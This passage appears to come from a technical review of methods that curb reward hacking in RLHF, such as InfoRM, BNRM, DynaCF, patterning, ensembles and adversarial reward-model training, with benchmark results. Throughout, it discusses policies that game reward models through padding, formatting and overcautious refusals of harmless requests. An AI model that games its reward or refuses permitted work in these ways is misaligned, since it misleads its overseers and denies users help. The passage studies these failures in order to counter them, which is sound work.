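Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators in labelling comparisons to train smaller reward models. Its "gold" score served as the independent measure of quality. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO for one pass over 20,000 prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the reward-model score kept rising, which is overoptimisation. The problem was worse when they flipped 25% of the labels at random. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, and the final gold score was higher than with an ordinary reward model at any KL penalty they tried.

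This is good evidence that the bottleneck works with noisy labels, but it is little evidence about shortcuts, because random flips don't favour any particular feature. If the gold model was itself biased towards long answers, the simulation also counted that bias as true quality.

In the second experiment, Miao and colleagues trained the reward models on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then optimised Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO for one epoch. GPT-4 compared the outputs, seeing each pair in both orders. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a tuned KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. The advantage was smaller on AlpacaFarm, a set of prompts from other sources. There, InfoRM's policy won 30.3% of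 comparisons and lost 29.2% against the policy trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models.

Miao and colleagues also tracked output length during training on a dozen sets of prompts, and found that policies trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter outputs than those trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 usually favours longer answers, which should have put the InfoRM policies at a disadvantage, so padding doesn't explain their wins. The shorter outputs are direct evidence of reduced shortcut exploitation, but they could have causes other than the removal of length from the reward. Miao and colleagues compared the policies after equal numbers of training steps, not at equal distances from the starting model. Some of the ordinary policy's extra length may also have been the repetition that appears when a policy overoptimises.

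*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four base models, where InfoRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. This is another reason to doubt that InfoRM stops reward models from relying on length or formatting, since accuracy should have improved more on a benchmark designed to test for that reliance. However, the overall score includes easy pairs in which style favours the correct answer, and losses on those pairs could hide gains on the hard ones.

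### Penalising unusual outputs

The 2025 extension adds a second safeguard, which acts while the policy is training. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the topic. In InfoRM's latent space, the flagged responses lay far from the responses that the policy had written before reinforcement learning. The new method, IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

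r(x, y) − γ √( (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m) )

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of the earlier responses. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the average relative to the normal variation in that direction. A shift of two units is half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is four units, but four standard deviations where it is half a unit. Setting γ to 0.1 worked best.

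IBL penalises any departure from the policy's earlier behaviour, so it needs no description of the shortcut. But it cannot correct padding that was already common in the starting model, and it also penalises improvements that look unusual.

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of caution. If the reward is a weighted sum of the latent numbers and the preference data leave some uncertainty about the weights, the lowest reward compatible with the data is the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The proof assumes that the responses in the preference data came from the starting policy. The experiments don't meet this assumption because they pair Anthropic's comparisons with policies first trained on ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. A response that is typical of the policy may therefore be unlike those the reward model was trained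 on.

In the main experiments, Miao and colleagues trained each policy with PPO for one epoch on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and GPT-4 again judged the results. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method named won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Base model | InfoRM against ordinary reward with KL penalty, helpfulness | InfoRM against ordinary reward with KL penalty, harmlessness | InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone, harmlessness |
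|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 42.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 34.8 / 19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 43.6 / 17.9 |

InfoRM was far better on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, which often invite a harmful answer, it did no better overall than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and it lost more often than it won with two of the four base models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that hacking remained on harmlessness prompts, since InfoRM's win rate against the starting model declined late in training. Adding IBL recovered much of the loss. When the researchers cut the share of harmlessness prompts from a half to a third, IBL's lead over InfoRM alone fell from between 15 and 26 points to about nine.

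Some hacking plausibly remains because refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request, so cautious language predicts the label in these data. A bottleneck would then keep that feature, and the policy could learn to refuse harmless requests too. This fits the argument that predictive shortcuts survive compression, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

Miao and colleagues also report that IBL kept the share of latent outliers low throughout training. This is expected because IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance that defines an outlier. The GPT-4 comparisons and the length measurements are better evidence. The Llama2-7B policy wrote less with InfoRM than with the ordinary reward model, and even less with IBL.

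### Hacking that a length penalty leaves behind

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with an explicit length penalty and tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of the model it started from. Training was more stable than with plain PPO, but the win rate still declined in the later stages. They attribute this to forms of reward hacking that length does not capture, such as excessive caution.

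The result supports methods that don't depend on a list of shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty made the policy more cautious, because plain PPO may have led to just as much caution.

The same paper proposes EPPO, which leaves the reward model unchanged and penalises a change inside the policy. It measures how much the overall size of the policy's activations shrinks in the final layer, and reduces the reward when that amount differs from the starting model's. On Llama3-8B, EPPO beat both InfoRM and ODIN, which explicitly removes length. On helpfulness prompts, EPPO won 40% and lost 21% against InfoRM, and won 61% and lost 11% against ODIN. On harmlessness prompts, it won 48% and lost 20% against InfoRM, and won 44% and lost 22% against ODIN. Judged by their results against EPPO, InfoRM was stronger than ODIN on helpfulness but had no advantage on harmlessness, where caution was the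 main risk.

### Sparse, non-negative rewards

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the form of the score. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes

r(x, y) = θᵀΦ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ is the strength of one factor in this response, and each Φ is how much that factor is worth across all responses. Both have Gamma priors, which allow only positive values and can place most of their probability near zero, so the model should use few factors unless the data support more.

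Exact inference is impractical, so the language model outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution for θ. This distribution is also confined to positive numbers and is easy to sample during training. The model learns a similar distribution for Φ. The training objective is the likelihood of the preference labels minus η times the KL divergence of these distributions from their priors.

Duan and colleagues expect sparsity to suppress shortcuts in two ways. If only a few factors are active in each response, the model is less likely to mix accuracy and length in a single factor. If only a few factors contribute to the reward overall, the weights of those that predict preference unreliably should drop to zero. This second mechanism would work for a shortcut that predicts preference in only part of the data. But if longer responses are preferred throughout the dataset, length is a reliable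 predictor, and a sparse model would likely keep it.

The prior may have little effect. At the best value of η tested, 10⁻⁵, 1,000 units of divergence add only 0.01 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for an untrained Bradley–Terry model. Much of the sparsity may come from the encoder's ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Because BNRM does not allow negative values, it can give padding no credit but cannot subtract points for it. It has to reward concision as a separate factor, and a factor for concise problem-solving reappeared across training runs with different random seeds.

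On the hard split of RM-Bench, BNRM's scores correlated much less with length than an ordinary reward model's (0.123 versus 0.488), but BNRM still chose the padded wrong answer in most pairs. Its overall score and its results on the other splits imply an accuracy of about 36% on the hard pairs, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. Both models were trained from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 comparisons.

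Duan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with their method and used it to train two Llama-3 policies with PPO, for one epoch on 20,000 prompts. They measured quality with eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. They report an average gain of 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the eight scores they list average 67.5 before training and 75.0 after, a gain of 7.5. Nearly all of that gain comes from two tests. On one of them, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. One epoch of preference training is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the improvement probably comes from a change in how it formatted its answers.

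The average for the other policy, OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, rose only from 62.1 to 62.3 by the same calculation. Four of the five other methods had higher averages on that policy, and the fifth, InfoRM, had 62.0.

Preference tests were more favourable. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the BNRM-trained Llama-3.1 policy to the original model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%. These results show improvement over the original model, but not that BNRM is better than an ordinary reward model, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained with one. Duan and colleagues measured length only in relation to reward scores, so the trained policy's winning answers could have been longer or shorter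 than the original's.

### Using disagreement between annotators

More information about the annotators could help where compression and sparsity cannot. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a response as the product of hidden variables, some relevant to quality and others spurious. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the relevant variables up to an invertible transformation, which means it may encode them differently but loses no information about them and mixes in nothing spurious.

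One version of the theorem requires a surrogate, an observed measure of the shortcut such as length. It defines the good variables as the largest set that is statistically independent of the surrogate. This is named-shortcut debiasing. With length as the surrogate, the definition would class useful detail as spurious, because useful detail isn't independent of length.

The label-free version uses several annotators instead of labels. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. The variables worth keeping are the ones every annotator uses. If one annotator rewards accuracy, clarity and length, and another rewards accuracy, clarity and bullet points, the shared variables are accuracy and clarity.

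The proof requires the hidden variables to vary enough across responses, and the annotators' weights to vary enough that no variable always moves in step with another. It also requires the distribution of rewards to determine its own parameters, a mild technical condition. Two further assumptions connect the shared variables with quality: every annotator responds to every variable that matters, and no spurious variable influences every annotator.

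Ordinary preference data are unlikely to meet these last two conditions. Annotators who cannot check a proof may ignore its accuracy, in which case accuracy is no longer a factor all annotators share, and the method discards it. All annotators may also prefer longer or more confident prose, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not distinguish a spurious factor used by every annotator from a genuine one. When a single language model supplies all the labels, all of its biases are shared by definition.

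The theory also requires a separate numerical reward from each annotator, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide. A developer could collect data that identifies each annotator and has enough overlap between annotators to estimate their individual preferences. In their experiments, Ng and colleagues use the version with a known surrogate, so they don't train a reward model or a policy with the label-free version.

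## Reweighting the preference pairs

Compressing a reward model doesn't remove a shortcut that helps predict people's choices. Reweighting keeps the data but changes how much each preference pair counts in training, so that the reward model learns less from pairs a shortcut could explain. Reward models trained this way do better on comparisons in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. There is little evidence on whether policies trained with them exploit shortcuts less. The main test with a trained policy is from 2023 and used a method designed to counter length bias.

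### Learning what a weak model misses

The idea comes from text classification, where models often get the right answer for the wrong reason. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) cites a reading test on which a model that saw the questions without the passage scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%. Researchers who know the shortcut can build a model that uses only that shortcut, as in this case. Those who don't can train a weak model, with too few parameters or too little training to learn anything difficult. They assume that the weak model learns mostly shortcuts, and train the main model to rely on what it misses.

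One way to do this is to weight each training example. Suppose that the longer response won 56% of comparisons, as in the WebGPT data, and that a weak reward model has learned only this. It gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.56 when the longer response won and 0.44 when the shorter one did. If each pair's weight is one minus that probability, the pairs won by longer responses and the pairs won by shorter ones have equal total weight (0.56 × 0.44 in both cases), and length no longer predicts the winner. The method needs no length labels, and the same arithmetic works for any other feature the weak model picks up.

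A product of experts instead multiplies the two models' predicted probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the main model scores the chosen response *a* points above the rejected one, and the weak model scores it *b* points above, the combined probability of the correct ranking is σ(*a* + *b*). Training then raises *a* in proportion to 1 − σ(*a* + *b*). At the start, when *a* is zero, this quantity is 0.12 for a pair that the weak model ranks correctly by two points and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points, so the main model learns about seven times as much from the wrongly ranked pair.

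Both techniques need the weak model to learn the shortcut and little else. If it also learns easy parts of quality, such as whether an answer is in the right language, the main model gets less training signal for them. Training the two models together adds another problem, because the loss depends only on the sum of their outputs. If annotators' choices follow quality + 0.5 × length, the loss is the same whether the weak model or the main one learns the length term. Only differences in capacity and learning speed make the weak model more likely to learn it.

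Equalising the two groups may not be enough either. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data by length, the correlation between reward and length barely changed.

### The 2023 test with PPO

Shen and colleagues used a product of experts, in which a small reward model learns the length bias and is discarded before PPO. The main expert had 7 billion parameters and the small one 560 million. Random noise in the small expert's inputs obscures what the words mean but leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so length is one of the few things this expert can still detect easily.

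The noise would also obscure a shortcut that depends on wording, such as flattery or a confident tone, so the main expert could still learn it. There is therefore little reason to expect the method to work on shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

The second expert also has to be too weak to learn much about quality. In an experiment with different model sizes, its accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and was within a percentage point of the main expert's at every size. Estimating length doesn't take billions of parameters, so the larger versions had presumably learned a good deal about quality too.

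Shen and colleagues trained policies from three starting models and tested them on two sets of prompts. Outputs lengthened most for the policy that started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned Llama model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, PPO made this policy's outputs 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the product of experts. Across all six combinations of starting model and prompt set, the product of experts reduced the added length by 51% to 70%.

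They also ran PPO on Alpaca with the second expert as the only reward. The outputs were about as long as those trained with the ordinary reward model, and a separate reward model built on GPT-J scored them lower than the starting model's outputs. This is good evidence that the second expert had learned to reward length without quality.

Human judges preferred the product-of-experts policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time. They preferred it to the starting model less often, 54.2% of the time for humans and 56.4% for GPT-4, so ordinary PPO may have made the starting model's answers worse. The human evaluation was small. The GPT-J reward model scored the new policy slightly below the ordinary one in all six combinations, though it may give longer answers higher scores.

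The drop in correlation between reward and length was a poor predictor of how much the new reward model reduced output length. With Alpaca, where it reduced length the most, the rank correlation fell only from 0.18 to 0.14. With BLOOMZ, another open model, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but ordinary PPO had lengthened that policy's outputs by only about 2 to 5%, so there was little added length to remove.

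Weak learners are still an established way to find unknown shortcuts in classification, but no later study seems to have trained a policy against a reward model debiased with a weak learner.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Researchers have tested newer reweighting methods mainly on *RM-Bench*, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built from 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so a reward model cannot score well just by preferring the stronger model's writing. For chat, the team induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety prompts include harmful requests, where the right response is to refuse, and harmless requests that sound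 alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where refusing is wrong.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three splits:

- **Easy:** the right response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
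- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

One example shows why the Hard split is difficult. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing clause to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19.

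A reward model that ignores style should score about the same on all three splits. A preference for elaborate answers raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy, and a preference for plain ones does the opposite. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore indicates the direction and strength of the style preference, while Normal accuracy mostly reflects how well the model judges correctness. But in chat, a reward model that penalises length also has a small advantage on the Normal split, because the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351.

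### Testing each pair during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reward model's scoring of a pair depends on surface style, and gives less weight to pairs where it depends heavily on style. Before training, it generates up to six rewrites of each chosen response with rules that strip headings and bullets, remove repetition and filler, tone down confident phrasing, and shorten answers much longer than the rejected one. Rewrites must keep most of the original words and, in mathematics and code, every number.

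During training, the current reward model scores the originals and the rewrites. Let m be the original margin, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let mₖ be the margin when rewrite k replaces the chosen response. The sensitivity s and the weight w of the pair are

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of rewrites with mₖ < 0)

w = max( w_min, 1 − γs )

The first term of s is the average shift in the margin. The second counts preference flips, where the rejected response scores higher than the rewritten one. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with each pair's term multiplied by its weight w.

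Suppose the chosen response leads by 0.8 points. Without its bullets it leads by 0.5, and without its filler it trails by 0.1. The shifts are 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.6, and one of the two rewrites flips the preference. With μ = 0.2, sensitivity is 0.7. In the main experiments γ is 1 and w_min is 0.1, so this pair would get 0.3 times the normal weight. If the chosen response has nothing to strip away, there is no valid rewrite and the pair keeps its full weight.

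Because it uses the absolute value, DynaCF responds to style preferences in either direction, so there is no need to guess whether the reward model rewards or penalizes length. But its designers chose the cues and wrote code to remove each one. Although no training pair has a shortcut label, the method is close to named-shortcut debiasing. A shortcut that this code doesn't remove, such as agreement with the user's mistaken belief, would not affect the weights.

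Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Hard accuracy improved with no real loss on the Easy split. Normal accuracy also rose, so part of the gain probably comes from better judgement of correctness and not from a weaker style preference. That preference is still large. The 4-billion-parameter model picks the right answer 91% of the time when style favours it and 50% when style favours the wrong one, so elaborate answers could still raise a policy's expected reward.

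Accuracy depended heavily on when and how often the researchers calculated sensitivity. On Qwen3-4B, calculating it once before training gave a Hard accuracy of 38.5%, and calculating it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%. Both were lower than with no reweighting. Results improved steadily as the researchers recalculated more often. They explain that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences that the test is supposed to detect, so its scores pick out the wrong pairs. The other splits support this explanation. Easy and Normal accuracy also fell when the scores came from before training, which would be expected if the weights had suppressed useful pairs. Overcorrecting for style would have raised Hard accuracy.

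Using the rewrites as extra training pairs, rather than only to set weights, also lowered average accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to as low as 71.8%. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

### Patterning

DynaCF edits responses to find the pairs to down-weight. Patterning, the method Wang and colleagues use, instead estimates how each training pair affects performance on RM-Bench. The method's information about style comes from the benchmark's splits. Wang and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model, trained from Gemma-2-9b-it on 74,508 pairs, and sample slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well. For each version, they record the loss on each RM-Bench split and on the training pairs.

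The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to training pair j is

χⱼ(φ) = −Cov( φ, ℓⱼ − L )

where ℓⱼ is the loss on that pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. If versions that fit the pair unusually well tend to do badly on the Hard split, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility positive. Giving that pair more weight should then raise the Hard loss.

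The next step works backwards from the changes the researchers want. Their main target is (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, so it deliberately asks for worse performance on Easy. Three requirements leave tens of thousands of weights almost entirely undetermined, and the pseudo-inverse χ⁺ of the susceptibility matrix selects the smallest overall change that meets them. Suppose there were one benchmark loss and two training pairs, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1. To lower the loss by one unit, the pseudo-inverse would change the weights by −0.3 and −0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Most of the change falls on the pair with the larger effect. The weight of pair j in the full method is

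ρⱼ = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ

where dμ is the target and α sets the strength. About 5% of the weights come out negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses, so the reward model learns the opposite of the annotators' verdict. They then train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

The calculation assumes small changes, but the weights vary substantially, with a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average near one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives only a direction at this strength, and that experiments are needed to determine whether that direction is useful.

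Over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4, though the researchers had consulted that benchmark when choosing the target. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model.

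### Removing a preference or reversing it

A gain on Hard with an equal loss on Easy could mean that the reward model has stopped responding to style, which had been helping it on Easy and hurting it on Hard. The policy would then gain no reward from padding or brevity in themselves, so length should change only when a better answer needs it. The same result could also mean that the reward model now scores plain answers higher in some kinds of comparison, in which case the policy can raise its reward by cutting useful content.

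An experiment in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that high Hard accuracy cannot distinguish the two. SteerRM edits the reward model's internal activations as the model scores a response, without reweighting data or retraining anything. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 responses in both Markdown and plain text, with the same wording. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find ten features that were consistently stronger with Markdown, and set those features to zero. As a simpler comparison, they subtracted the average difference in activations between the two formats.

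The table gives results for one of their reward models, for patterning, and for a cruder reweighting that Wang and colleagues based on length alone. The last column is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
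| Gemma 2 9B, length-only weights (one run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −25.7 |
| Skywork 8B, ordinary | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 41.6 |
| Skywork 8B, SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 27.4 |
| Skywork 8B, simple subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −60.7 |

Simple subtraction has by far the best Hard score, but the resulting reward model is nearly useless because it strongly prefers plain answers and is barely better than guessing when styles match. The length-only weights also reversed the preference. SteerRM weakened it without reversing it, including on average across six reward models, where Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by 1.0. SteerRM is named-shortcut debiasing because the 500 pairs define the shortcut. The main experiments test it only on fixed responses.

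By its totals, patterning also seems to have weakened the style preference without reversing it. The results by type of prompt are less uniform.

| Prompts | Easy / Normal / Hard before | Easy / Normal / Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 |
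| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 |

Chat comes closest to having its style bias removed, because Easy and Hard accuracy end up level, but both are more than eight points below Normal. Either comparisons across styles are inherently harder, or the reward model still favours elaborate answers on some prompts and plain ones on others. In the second case, the preferences cancel out on average, but a policy could still raise its reward by padding some answers and trimming others.

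The reward model's preference for elaborate answers is weaker but still strong in mathematics, and it has hardly changed in code. A policy trained with this reward model would probably keep padding its solutions in both domains.

The preference has clearly reversed for harmless requests that sound alarming. Even when both responses have the same style, the reward model now scores the refusal higher in about a quarter of comparisons, up from 8%. A policy optimised against it would be rewarded for briefly refusing reasonable questions, which is arguably worse than answering them at too great a length.

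Wang and colleagues traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the preference in 27% of them. Resetting their weights to one cut the drop in Easy accuracy on the alarming-sounding requests from 44.1 points to 13.3 and left the overall gain on Hard intact.

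They also tried a more detailed target, with separate goals for each type of prompt. It weakened the style preference in all five types without reversing it in any. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.6. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, three times the loss with the simpler target. In chat, Hard accuracy was still only 42.0%, compared with 88.5% on Easy, so most of the incentive to write elaborate chat answers remained.

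Better data can raise scores much more than either reweighting target. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs, which scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Reweighting is more useful to a developer who cannot collect data on that scale.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy either, so these predictions remain untested. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, found that higher Hard accuracy in chat went with less style bias in policies trained with PPO, but they compared only four reward models, which differed in training data rather than debiasing method. Wang and colleagues suggest applying patterning to measurements of the policy itself, so that the weights would target reward hacking directly.

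## Ensembles, adversarial training and retraining on discovered exploits

Reweighting can counter a shortcut only if it shows up in the training pairs or a benchmark. Another group of methods searches for responses that a reward model scores too highly and uses them to correct the reward. Developers don't have to guess the shortcut beforehand, although some of these methods involve naming it once it is found. Policies trained on the corrected reward usually exploit shortcuts less than ordinary policies do, or start later. But each search misses some exploits, and when one team retrained a reward model on the exploits a policy had found, the next policy exploited the new model too.

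### What the members of an ensemble agree on

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, a response that fools one should not fool the others, and disagreement between them is a warning sign. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores:

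- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The last two are designed to be cautious. With best-of-n, they prevented overoptimisation even at 12,500 samples per prompt. With PPO, they only reduced it, but adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

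These results come from a simulation much like InfoRM's, with a "gold" reward model as the judge and, in one version, a quarter of the labels flipped at random. They are weak evidence about shortcuts for the same reasons as InfoRM's results, and also because ensembles are well suited to random errors, which affect each member a little differently.

Ensembles are much less useful against a shortcut that all the members share. Suppose every member computes quality + 0.5 × length, plus its own random error. All three combinations still add 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length. If three members instead add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points, the lowest score still adds 0.3 for responses longer than average. The variance penalty grows with the square of length, so extra length eventually stops raising the penalized score. But at λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n, this happens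 only when a response is about 19 standard deviations longer than average.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem in practice, using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar held-out accuracy, but when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

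Drawing ensemble members from different pretraining runs improved results on a summarisation task. As judged by a larger reward model, this kind of ensemble gave a 90% win rate against the starting model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can also mislead, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The lowest score could simply come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

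Even the more varied ensembles rewarded several shortcuts. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes highly, so disagreement between them did not reveal the shortcuts.

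Lists were about equally common in the preferred and rejected responses, so a simple check of the labels would probably have missed this shortcut. The imbalance may have been too small to notice, or the reward models may have generalised in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but all their members can make the same mistake far from the training data.

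### Training an attacker

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which uses disagreement between reward models to find bad responses instead of penalising it throughout training. In a simulated test, the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and response quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for responses written to provoke disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad response only when it is extreme.

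Adv-RM first trains an attacker, a copy of the starting policy, to write responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. If r₁ is the score from the model under attack and r₂ the score from the other, the attacker's reward is

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), provided that r₁(x, y) > T(x)

T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives the starting model's responses to that prompt. A response that scores below T(x) gets a lower reward than any response that scores above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so lowering the second score increases the attacker's reward far more than raising the first.

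The researchers keep the responses that beat the threshold and produce disagreement at least 1.96 standard deviations above normal. They pair each one, as the rejected response, with an above-average response from the starting model as the chosen one. They add about 1,000 of these preference pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer work.

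The attacker found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the reward model, human judges agreed that the attacker's response was worse.

To test the effect on policies, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, an online method that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the policy peaked after 50 steps in a simulated setting and after about 80 with human preference data. On the human data, the policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary policy. In the simulation, its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training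 could continue longer without harming the policy.

The same experiments also tested RRM in online training, where it was a strong competitor to Adv-RM but less stable. This is modest evidence that RRM's benefits persist under stronger optimisation.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a response that all the reward models wrongly score highly. Ensembles have the same weakness, but the attacker's reward makes it worse in Adv-RM. If both reward models add 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length, then at λ = 10 an attacker that pads its response by one standard deviation gains 0.5 points from one model and loses 5 from the other. This pushes the search away from shortcuts that the models share and towards oddities that only one of them scores highly.

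Ordinary policies also seem to exploit reward models more mildly than the attacker does. After a policy was trained for three times the optimal number of steps, many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Human judges counted the policy's responses as successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of comparisons. Even so, responses from policies trained with Adv-RM grew little in length in the simulation. The experiments don't show why, since the attacker had little incentive to find padding exploits.

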